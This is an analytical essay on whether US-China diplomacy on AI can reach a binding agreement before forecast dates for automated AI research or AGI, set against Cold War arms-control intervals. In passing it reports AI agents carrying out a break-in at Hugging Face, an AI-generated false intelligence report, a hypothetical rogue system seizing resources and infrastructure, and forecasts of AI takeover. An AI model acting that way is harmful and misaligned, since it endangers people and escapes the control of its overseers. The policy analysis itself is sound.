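Researchers and forecasters publish forecasts of when AI will reach a stated capability, and diplomats could treat these dates as rough deadlines. If Washington and Beijing take as long to get from an incident channel to a binding agreement as Washington and Moscow took after the hotline, the agreement could come well before the forecast dates or years after them. Which happens depends mostly on the forecast used, because the dates range from 2027 to 2050 and refer to different capabilities.

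### Five forecasts and a company target

| Source and date | What it is about | Date given | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | One author's odds: 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Progress goes as fast as is technically feasible |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
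| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | The same |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists | Median 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, September 2026 | AGI | Median February 2033 | None stated |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A company goal, not a forecast |

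The AI Futures Project is a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. An automated coder, its first milestone, is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated its arrival from METR's time horizons, from AI companies' revenue and from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They trust uplift most. The simple version of that method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

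months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's middle estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and five months for the uplift's excess over 1 to double. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and ends in May 2028. If the uplift in August was already 4, the average that Anthropic's staff had reported in a survey, the wait shrinks to 13 months and ends in September 2027. The forecasters suspect that the staff overestimate. Brendan Halstead was more cautious and lowered the full model's odds of an automated coder arriving by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

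Three months later the group moved its forecast dates much earlier. In its report of 5 November, METR had guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's roughly twofold acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Such an AI could presumably replace programmers too, so this implies an automated coder by 2027.

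Their methods give dates more than a year apart. A version of their main model that keeps only the runs matching METR's estimate has a median of February 2027, while extrapolating from staff's estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The evidence is also hard to judge. METR wrote that much of what it saw at Anthropic but could not publish had several plausible interpretations. According to The Indian Express, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated in informal polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

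The expert panel expects AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts by AI specialists and people with strong forecasting records of when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

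Multiplying by 80% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts even odds near 2057 rather than 2050. This estimate is crude, because the medians of separate questions don't combine exactly. The panel may also have been too cautious on one short-term question. It expected the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, but METR had already published a reading of 3.1 hours in May 2026.

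A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog reported that the median date for AGI, as of 4 September 2026, was February 2033 on Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers. The reader didn't name the question, and Metaculus has more than one on AGI, so the date is useful as a middle case but shouldn't carry much weight.

OpenAI's date, March 2028, is its goal for having an automated AI researcher. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this an "internal goal" that the company might well miss, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Companies have commercial reasons to announce ambitious goals, but their managers also know their own plans, so the target is at least evidence of what OpenAI is trying to build.

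These different definitions explain some, but not all, of the spread in dates. An AI could automate research at one laboratory long before it outperformed professionals in every office job. But AI Futures forecasters put the chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. That would take at least as much skill as the panel's AGI, which the panel gives about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. The two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve. The panel answered six months before METR's report, but Ramez Naam, whose comparison of benchmarks with real research tasks came out after the report, still thinks the short forecasts are badly wrong.

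The conditions also affect how well each date works as a deadline. The AI Futures dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, which is the right assumption for estimating how long diplomats have if they achieve nothing. The panel's question had no such condition, so some members may have picked late dates because they expect governments to intervene.

### Adding Cold War intervals to September 2026

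Journalists compared the AI incident channel to the nuclear hotline almost at once. ChinaTechNews.com published *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) on the day after Xi's visit to Washington under a headline that called the channel "nuclear-hotline-style". The projection takes the comparison literally:

projected date = 25 September 2026 + (date of Cold War agreement − 20 June 1963)

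The second date is the signing of the hotline memorandum. The table applies the formula to four of the binding agreements that followed over the next nine years, using both their signature and entry-into-force dates.

| Cold War agreement | Days from hotline to signature | Projected signature | Projected entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 46 | 10 November 2026 | 15 January 2027 |
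| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | 1,317 | 4 May 2030 | 15 January 2031 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 1,838 | 7 October 2031 | 10 June 2033 |
| SALT I, 1972 | 3,263 | 1 September 2035 | 9 January 2036 |

The first date has passed without a binding agreement. Two days later, the incident channel was still under development, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). When Trump announced "joint guardrails" on 20 November, he did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

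Despite the missed date, AI diplomacy may not have fallen behind the pace of Cold War arms control. The closer match for the September announcement may be the American working paper of December 1962, which came 236 days before the test ban. The same interval from 25 September ends on 19 May 2027.

### Which intervals would be in time

The next table shows whether a treaty signed after the same wait as the Non-Proliferation Treaty or SALT I would come before each forecast date. If a forecast gives only a year, the table uses the middle of that year, except for the superhuman researcher, where it uses the end of 2027.

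| Deadline | Non-Proliferation Treaty interval, October 2031 | SALT I interval, September 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher, end of 2027 | 3.8 years late | 7.7 years late |
| OpenAI's target, March 2028 | 3.5 years late | 7.4 years late |
| Metaculus median for AGI, February 2033 | 1.4 years early | 2.5 years late |
| Panel's 25% date for AGI, 2039 | 7.7 years early | 3.8 years early |
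| Panel's median for AGI, 2050 | 18.7 years early | 14.8 years early |

If the AI Futures forecast is right or OpenAI meets its target, governments would need to move about as fast as they did in the sprint to the test ban. If the Metaculus date is right, a treaty negotiated at the pace of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could be signed a year before that date but would enter into force four months after it. If the panel's dates are right, the early Cold War pace would be quick enough even for limits with verification.

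These verdicts can change within months because the forecasts do. In January 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and put superintelligence at 2034, according to the Irish Examiner. An agreement that took as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have come in time for that date. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the whole group expected the harder milestone in 2027. Before the METR report, even the group's most aggressive model run had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by then at less than 4%. Although events rated that unlikely do happen, the group concludes that the model was wrong and has not settled why.

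Other forecasters who accept the METR report don't all expect a superhuman researcher in 2027. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance at somewhat under half, and would be surprised but not shocked if none existed by the end of 2028. He also describes Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, as predicting a potential takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months. On that forecast, any Cold War interval longer than the one before the test ban would be too long to be useful.

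### Why the projection is weak

Each interval in the projection comes from a single case, so there is no way to tell how much it might vary. Washington and Beijing provide a second case for the wait between a crisis channel and a binding limit. They agreed on a direct line between their presidents in April 1998, and more than 28 years later they still have no bilateral treaty limiting each other's nuclear weapons. For Washington and Moscow, the wait was 46 days. The two waits are too far apart for an average to be useful. One could argue that the American–Chinese case is the better guide, since it involves the same two governments, or the worse one, since for most of that time China had a far smaller arsenal and little reason to accept a cap.

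The 46 days are also misleading because test-ban talks had begun in 1958, so most of the negotiating was over before the two governments signed the hotline memorandum. American and Chinese officials have held no comparable talks on AI. If they had begun serious work on a treaty the day they agreed on the channel, and took as long as the test ban did from its first experts' conference, five years and one month, they would finish on 30 October 2031. That date is within a month of the one from the Non-Proliferation Treaty interval, but only by coincidence. If they instead took 1.9 years, the median time from the opening of talks for the nine Cold War agreements, they would finish in August 2028. Both dates also assume that the talks succeed.

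The United States and China may not be close to opening a negotiation on AI limits. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four people who attended the 2024 Geneva talks recalled that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned quickly to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre in Washington, saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. He said this in May, before the September agreement, which created a dialogue but no mandate to negotiate limits.

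The hotline also did not bring about the test ban, which came 46 days later. The Cuban missile crisis had given Washington and Moscow a reason to want both. Counting from the end of the crisis, the test ban took 281 days. The closest thing to such a shock for AI came in the spring of 2026, when the skill of Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, at breaking into computer systems alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. According to the Los Angeles Times, this alarm prompted the discussions on reviving an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing. It was enough to restart talks, but I doubt it could push the two governments to accept limits, since Mythos had not brought them close to war with each other, as the missile crisis had done with Washington and Moscow.

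For the two later treaties, the hotline is an even more arbitrary starting point. Ireland began the diplomacy that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1958, more than four years before the hotline, and Johnson proposed the talks that became SALT in 1967, almost four years after it. A projection from those events would need equivalents in AI diplomacy, and no state has yet won a UN resolution calling for a treaty to stop the spread of the most capable AI systems, as Ireland did for nuclear weapons. The 2031 and 2035 dates are therefore best read as illustrations of a five-year and a nine-year wait, not as predictions.

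### Before the threshold or after it

These comparisons treat a forecast date as a deadline, which is right only if an agreement must come before the system is built. That is clearly true of a ban on building it. Lifland and colleagues want a pause in frontier development, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher share human aims and that China could probably steal the method for training one. Such an agreement would be of little use once the system exists and is designing its successors.

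In that case, governments would have to sign a treaty before the forecast date, because it also needs time to take effect. The test ban entered into force 66 days after it was signed. At that pace, a treaty would need signatures by 26 October 2027 to be in force by the end of that year. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took 612 days, and at that pace governments would have had to sign by 28 April 2026, five months before they agreed on an incident channel.

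A median date is also a poor deadline for anything that must not be late, because a government that finished exactly on that date would have a 50% chance of being too late. A cautious government would plan for a much earlier date, even if it trusted the slower forecasters. A one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039 is hard to ignore if the consequences could be severe, though even that date leaves time for a wait as long as SALT I's.

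The superpowers mostly agreed to limit nuclear weapons after they had built them. The test ban came after 18 years of nuclear explosions but still ended American, British and Soviet testing in the atmosphere, and SALT I capped missile launchers almost nine years later. The Baruch Plan, the one serious attempt to agree on control before a rival had the bomb, failed. Governments did act in advance in Antarctica and in space, where no one had yet placed nuclear weapons.

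The Non-Proliferation Treaty came after five countries had tested a nuclear weapon but before most others had tried to build one, and it mainly affected the second group. An AI agreement could work similarly. If American and Chinese companies had automated their research by 2028, a treaty in 2031 could no longer prevent that, but it might still keep the most dangerous systems from spreading to other states or to criminals. Rules on human control of nuclear launches and on warning of incidents would be useful however capable AI becomes, and arguably more useful as armed forces rely on it more.

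Whether the nuclear pattern carries over to AI depends on what happens once AI crosses the threshold. After 1949 both superpowers had the bomb and remained in control of it, so they had something to bargain over in 1963 and 1972. If an automated researcher let one country pull far ahead within months, that country would have little reason to agree to limits. If people lost control of the systems, there might be nobody left to make an agreement work. If the systems improve only gradually, as Naam's data on real tasks suggest, a treaty in the 2030s would come late but still be worth having, as the test ban was.

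## Does the comparison show that AI diplomacy is too slow?

The lags and forecast dates do not amount to a verdict by themselves. Anyone who concludes from them that AI diplomacy is too slow also has to make four assumptions:

1. Governments must move in order, from talks to channels to treaties.
2. They will keep to the pace they have shown so far.
3. AI will go on improving at its own pace, whatever governments do.
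4. The nuclear record is a fair guide to how long the remaining steps take.

If all four hold and one of the shorter forecasts is right, a binding agreement between Washington and Beijing will probably come after the systems it should control. None of them holds completely, but correcting the errors would not always make a timely agreement more likely.

### Do talks and channels have to come before treaties?

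The Cold War powers did not follow this order. By the time Washington and Moscow agreed on the hotline in June 1963, they had already signed two binding agreements, the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Antarctic Treaty, and the Antarctic Treaty included inspections. They had also been negotiating over a test ban for more than four years. From 1958 to 1961 they stopped testing without any joint text.

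The most demanding proposal, the Baruch Plan, came at the beginning. It would have put dangerous atomic work under a world authority, and after it failed, governments settled for less. *You need to know about the Baruch plan* describes the atomic agency that began work in 1957 as much weaker and calls its controls "partial measures".

People on opposite sides of the AI debate believe that early steps lead to later ones. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, credits the SALT agreements with preparing the way for later treaties that cut arsenals. *AI Dialogue with China*, by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, supports talks with Beijing but warns that the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships in 1922, and the Biological Weapons Convention also started as talks. The institute opposes enforceable limits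 on American AI companies, arguing that other countries could use those limits to catch up.

Both groups choose talks that succeeded. The direct line that Washington and Beijing agreed on in 1998 has not led to a treaty limiting either side's nuclear weapons. Even the 1963 hotline led mainly to other confidence-building measures. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), it eventually produced one such measure, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987. The article cautions that negotiating these measures can become an end in itself.

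Countries can therefore reach a treaty without delay even if they lack a channel, and a working channel does not mean that a treaty is on its way. Technical preparation probably matters more. Bennett found that experts usually work out definitions and possible checks long before formal negotiations. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy think tank, recommends that American and Chinese officials begin with how to test models for extreme risks. Such talks would be the right kind of preparation, though they would count only as another meeting on the commitment scale.

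The order of steps does matter inside an agreement. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the Baruch Plan and the proposals around it, points out that international control had to come in stages, each of which would favour one side. The Baruch Plan started with a survey of Soviet resources, so Washington could have learned what it wanted and then abandoned the plan without revealing anything comparable. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that Moscow had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to go ahead.

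An AI agreement could run into the same trouble. *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, by the former American diplomat Kimmel, describes a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. Kimmel thinks the scenario is too optimistic about China. If the declarations came before the pause, the country that was behind would have to reveal how far behind it was before its rival gave anything up.

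### What a crisis line is worth without a treaty

A channel can be useful even if it leads to nothing further. Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Godek and Elmgren make a similar case in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, drawing on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They find that the two governments can keep a dialogue going when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both see some practical or strategic value in it.

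An AI crisis could require governments to act quickly. Lawfare describes a hypothetical case in which a new system at a laboratory in a third country starts gathering resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China might learn of it first, and the Chinese and American governments could have only minutes to act together. According to the 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a false intelligence report generated by AI almost "started a war" between the United States and China that spring, during the American operation against Iran.

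The objection is that Beijing may not answer. According to another article in War on the Rocks, Washington and Moscow used their line dozens of times, and in 1983 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called it "invaluable in major crises". But the Chinese military did not connect the American defence secretary's call during the balloon incident of 2023, and Kimmel fears the same could happen in a politically sensitive AI incident. The maritime talks are an encouraging precedent only for routine contact. In an emergency, a Chinese official might hesitate to answer without permission from above, even if the two sides had met often.

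This argument changes what counts as too late, but it doesn't settle whether diplomacy is too late. A limit on training has to be in place before the dangerous system exists. A crisis line is needed by the next crisis, and nobody can predict when that will be. If the spring report was as dangerous as the article says, the line was already late when Trump and Xi agreed on it in September, though it could still be in time for a worse case.

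### Does diplomacy keep a steady pace?

The United States and China took two steps on AI in the 911 days between the Woodside summit and 14 May 2026, or one every fifteen months. They took four in the next 189 days, which would have taken five years at the earlier rate. Trump and Xi met three times in that half-year, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and in September their officials held the first talks on AI in 28 months.

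The burst is a little less impressive on closer inspection. The New York talks and the Washington summit were five days apart and part of the same preparations, and Shenzhen counts only as a meeting unless one accepts the American account. Still, the burst could not have been predicted from any sensible average, so such an average is a poor guide to 2027.

Fear of the technology explains part of the change. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), published a week before the May summit, reported that alarm over Anthropic's Claude Mythos had apparently changed the administration's attitude, and that the White House was considering a government review of new models before release. It also described signs that China was taking the risks more seriously, including a technical committee's frank public assessment of weaknesses in Chinese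 models. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the Shanghai AI Lab had tested models for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to his company's. By mid-September, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

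The July break-in at Hugging Face could not have prompted the restart of the talks, because the presidents had already agreed on them in May. Officials had presumably also started planning a session before they knew who was responsible. Reuters first reported the plans on 21 July, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed on the same day that its own agents had carried out the attack.

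Trade, not fear of AI, brought Trump to Beijing in May 2026, on a visit he had originally planned for early April. When he and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, they did not agree to any AI dialogue. Both summits gave them the opportunity to agree to one, but they had an urgent reason to discuss AI only in May 2026. One comparison is thin evidence, but it suggests that an AI dialogue requires both an opportunity and an urgent reason, and either can disappear.

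Kimmel gives examples of the opportunity disappearing before. China suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues and the climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. The collision between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese jet in 2001 and the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 had similar effects. None of these events concerned the subjects of the talks that stopped. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so the next interruption could come soon.

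Negotiators also need time to agree on wording, even when political conditions are favorable. Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk* reports that the single sentence on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials were suspicious of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so Beijing would have to take a different position from Moscow to accept it. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on an incident channel five days after Bessent proposed one. They moved that quickly partly because they left the terms for later. Negotiating a channel with definitions, staff and rules on sensitive information might take as long as the Lima sentence did.

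Chris McGuire suggested in VOA that September's results are near the most the relationship can support. If he is right, the recent speed is misleading, because the two governments were doing what was easy.

Yet estimates of what the United States and China will agree to have been wrong before. In May Aalok Mehta saw almost no support in Washington for formal talks on governing AI, and in September Trump agreed to a standing dialogue. The Carnegie Endowment described a conversation in which both sides accept that the extreme risks are real as "previously impossible". But McGuire's reason, that China still believes it can catch up, is harder to dismiss than his estimate, because it concerns limits on AI more than talks about it. A country that thinks it can catch up has little reason to accept a cap while it is behind. Kimmel similarly sees China's nuclear build-up as a race for parity by a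 government that does not want to negotiate from a weaker position.

The Soviet Union accepted limits on its missiles only after building a force comparable to the American one. Limits on AI could likewise become possible once China has caught up with the United States, or has given up trying. On that reading, a binding agreement depends mainly on when the two governments come to see their positions as roughly equal, and more frequent meetings would not make that happen sooner.

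### Could governments or companies slow AI down?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from earlier in 2026, Amodei compares the meeting of AI and politics to a scene in *The Lord of the Rings* in which two hobbits try to rouse a wise old tree who needs a whole day to say hello, while an army cuts down his forest. He writes that in four years AI models have gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The comparison presents the technology's speed as a fact of nature to which politicians must adapt.

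But people choose how fast to train AI models, and some of the people who make that choice now want a way to go slower. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 names a few days later, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

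The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the open letter's signatories wanted governments to have the option of a stop or pause later, and did not call for either now. Their reason, quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, was that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the world has no means of slowing everyone together.

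Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but it gains by continuing whatever the others do. A company can still pause for its own reasons. Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adjust.

Calls for firmer measures followed. In early September the sponsors of three state AI safety laws, in a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), urged the companies to immediately agree on a framework for pacing. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry coordinate its pace, and governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Altman pledged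 that OpenAI would do the same.

According to a column in the Jewish World Review, OpenAI's chief scientist has also advocated "voluntary slowdowns" until companies share safety standards, and Anthropic said in June that slowing down would probably be good but that a pause would be extraordinarily difficult to enforce. As one reason for the difficulty, the column notes that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported any safety test results alongside a release in the past year. A shared standard would be hard to apply to companies that do not publish their test results.

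In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposed any global regulation that might "control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA. He called the technology "almost completely good" with some bad elements, and added that "we have to watch it". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called the same day for the two countries to coordinate against security risks and keep AI under human control. Xi had asked for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July. According to China's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also called for cooperation, but the account mentions no particular safety mechanism.

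Xi supports common rules, but that does not mean he supports a slowdown. Before the September summit, Chinese state media accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Kimmel, an American diplomat, thinks Beijing may see proposals to restrain AI as a covert way to contain China's rise. His reading is not an official Chinese position, but the suspicion is reasonable because the United States already tries to slow Chinese AI by controlling chips. If Washington proposed a joint slowdown while keeping those controls, Beijing would see it as an attempt to preserve the American lead.

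Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) conclude in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries are not ready to slow down but still have plenty to talk about. Dissenters in Washington include Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said that it could not wait until 2027. Neither government has adopted such a pause or ban.

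The possible gain from slowing AI development is large enough to explain why people keep proposing it. If the length of tasks that AI can handle keeps doubling every four months, it will double 15 times during a five-year treaty negotiation. Halving either the pace of AI progress or the negotiating time would cut that to seven and a half.

But a lasting slowdown would need an agreement between rivals, so it depends on the diplomacy it is supposed to help. The pace can also rise, as METR found at Anthropic. Until Washington and Beijing both accept some restraint, it is safer to plan for a pace that nobody controls and treat company pauses as short delays.

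### How good a guide is the nuclear record?

Even if AI and nuclear weapons were perfectly comparable, the Cold War record wouldn't establish that AI diplomacy is too slow, because it shows how long rivals took to reach agreements, not how long they could safely take. Washington and Moscow had no direct line during the Cuban missile crisis, and they got through it partly by luck. AI diplomacy could reach every agreement faster than Cold War diplomacy did and still be too late, or take longer and still be in time.

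Zaidi and Dafoe chose the nuclear case because it seemed the most promising precedent, but they also listed the ways in which it is a poor analogy. The table gives their main points and the likely effect of each on how quickly rivals could agree to limits.

| Feature | Nuclear technology in the 1940s | AI | Likely effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who develops it | States | Mostly private companies | Slower |
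| Knowledge | Closely guarded, apart from the basic science | International and largely public | Slower |
| Economic value | Unclear | Already large | Slower |
| Danger | Two destroyed cities | Subtle, theoretical or apparently fantastic | Slower |
| Outside checks | Tests and missile deployments are visible | Harder | Slower |
| Military value | Levels off once a country can strike back after any attack | No obvious plateau | Slower |
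| Relations between the leading powers | Wartime allies becoming enemies, with incompatible economic systems | Less of a zero-sum contest | Faster |
| Knowledge of each other | Little | More | Faster |

Their 2021 view of relations between Washington and Beijing now looks somewhat hopeful, but most of the other differences they listed have grown clearer since. On balance, the list suggests that limits on AI should take longer to agree on than limits on nuclear weapons did, so the projected treaty dates of 2031 and 2035 look early rather than cautious.

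Other critics go further and object to drawing lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw such lessons and collects the objections. Kaushik, for example, stresses that AI is a general-purpose technology used across the economy, whereas nuclear weapons are one narrow class of arms. Stewart points out that something digital is difficult to detect, and Sepasspour adds that AI develops quickly and unpredictably. In *AI & Warfare*, a 2024 Carnegie Council podcast, Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons, and his host also cautioned against applying traditional ideas of arms control to AI.

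Verification is the most important difference, because it held up the test ban for years. Baker, one of the researchers Hatz reviews, argues that governments could reduce the problem to one they have handled before by focusing on the chips that AI needs and developing the methods early. Sastry and colleagues favour the same approach but admit its limits. Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to find than uranium, and once someone releases a trained model, others can run copies of it without the hardware that trained it. Baker's case is therefore strongest for very large training runs and much weaker for systems that already exist.

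Another obstacle would remain even with better instruments. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a trade-off in which any monitoring open enough to reassure one side also exposes the other to danger. They doubt that any scheme in 1946 could have given Washington enough information without seeming a mortal threat to Moscow. An inspector in a Chinese or American data centre might learn much more than whether someone was training a forbidden model.

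*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology when they had no ready substitute. The best-known Cold War treaties fit this pattern. The test ban let both superpowers continue testing underground, and SALT I capped missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. If advanced AI has no substitute, the nuclear record contains no agreement of the kind campaigners now want, and so gives no measure of how long one takes to reach.

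*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) is less discouraging because it considers particular uses of AI instead of the whole technology. Scharre and Lamberth review attempts at arms control since ancient times and argue that success depends on how much states want a limit and how feasible it is. A weapon's military value is the strongest factor against a limit. It helps if the rule is clear, compliance can be checked and only a few states need to take part. They think a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that some narrower limits could work. The journal version, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023), sets out steps that governments could take now to improve the odds.

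By these criteria, a US–China rule that only humans may order a nuclear strike looks achievable, because it is easy to state and initially needs only two governments. Compliance would be hard to verify, since satellites can't show who made a decision. A cap on the most capable models looks less achievable, because their military value may be enormous and nobody has agreed on where to set the cap. Scharre and Lamberth also note that arms control is rare among rivals and hardest to achieve when they need it most.

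Today's diplomats have an easier job in other respects. Their predecessors had to invent the hotline, whereas Lawfare suggests that an AI line could use the existing links between Washington and Beijing. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers took on cyber incidents in 2013, and Obama used a link to Moscow in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about election interference, according to War on the Rocks. So existing arrangements can cover new kinds of emergency without a new treaty. Researchers in rival countries also talk to each other far more than they could in 1946. Kimmel cites a count of twelve unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West, and MacCarthy and Schonander credit one of them, run by Brookings and Tsinghua University since 2019, with helping to prepare the Geneva talks.

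These advantages help with talks and warnings more than with limits. Meanwhile, the limits that grew out of the Cold War are lapsing. New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and the great powers have little interest in new agreements, according to War on the Rocks. Confidence-building measures are also easy to leave. Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing military information under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on openness between armed forces.

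Hatz defends the analogy against its critics on grounds that do not depend on the two technologies being alike. Nuclear history provides a vocabulary for thinking about deterrence and stability, examples of plans that failed, and evidence that governments once took radical proposals seriously. These are good reasons to study the Baruch Plan, but they do not justify judging the pace of AI diplomacy by the nuclear timetable, which would require the two technologies to be closely similar.

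Zaidi and Dafoe give another reason not to draw lessons from the dates. The early nuclear years are a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome, so they advise readers to learn from how officials formed beliefs and made decisions instead. Baruch, for example, told the American public so often that Moscow must give up its veto that he left himself little room to compromise. Critics at the time thought the veto would hardly matter if the scheme broke down. Trump has now told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes global regulation of AI. If he later wants a binding agreement with Beijing, he will need to explain why it isn't global regulation.
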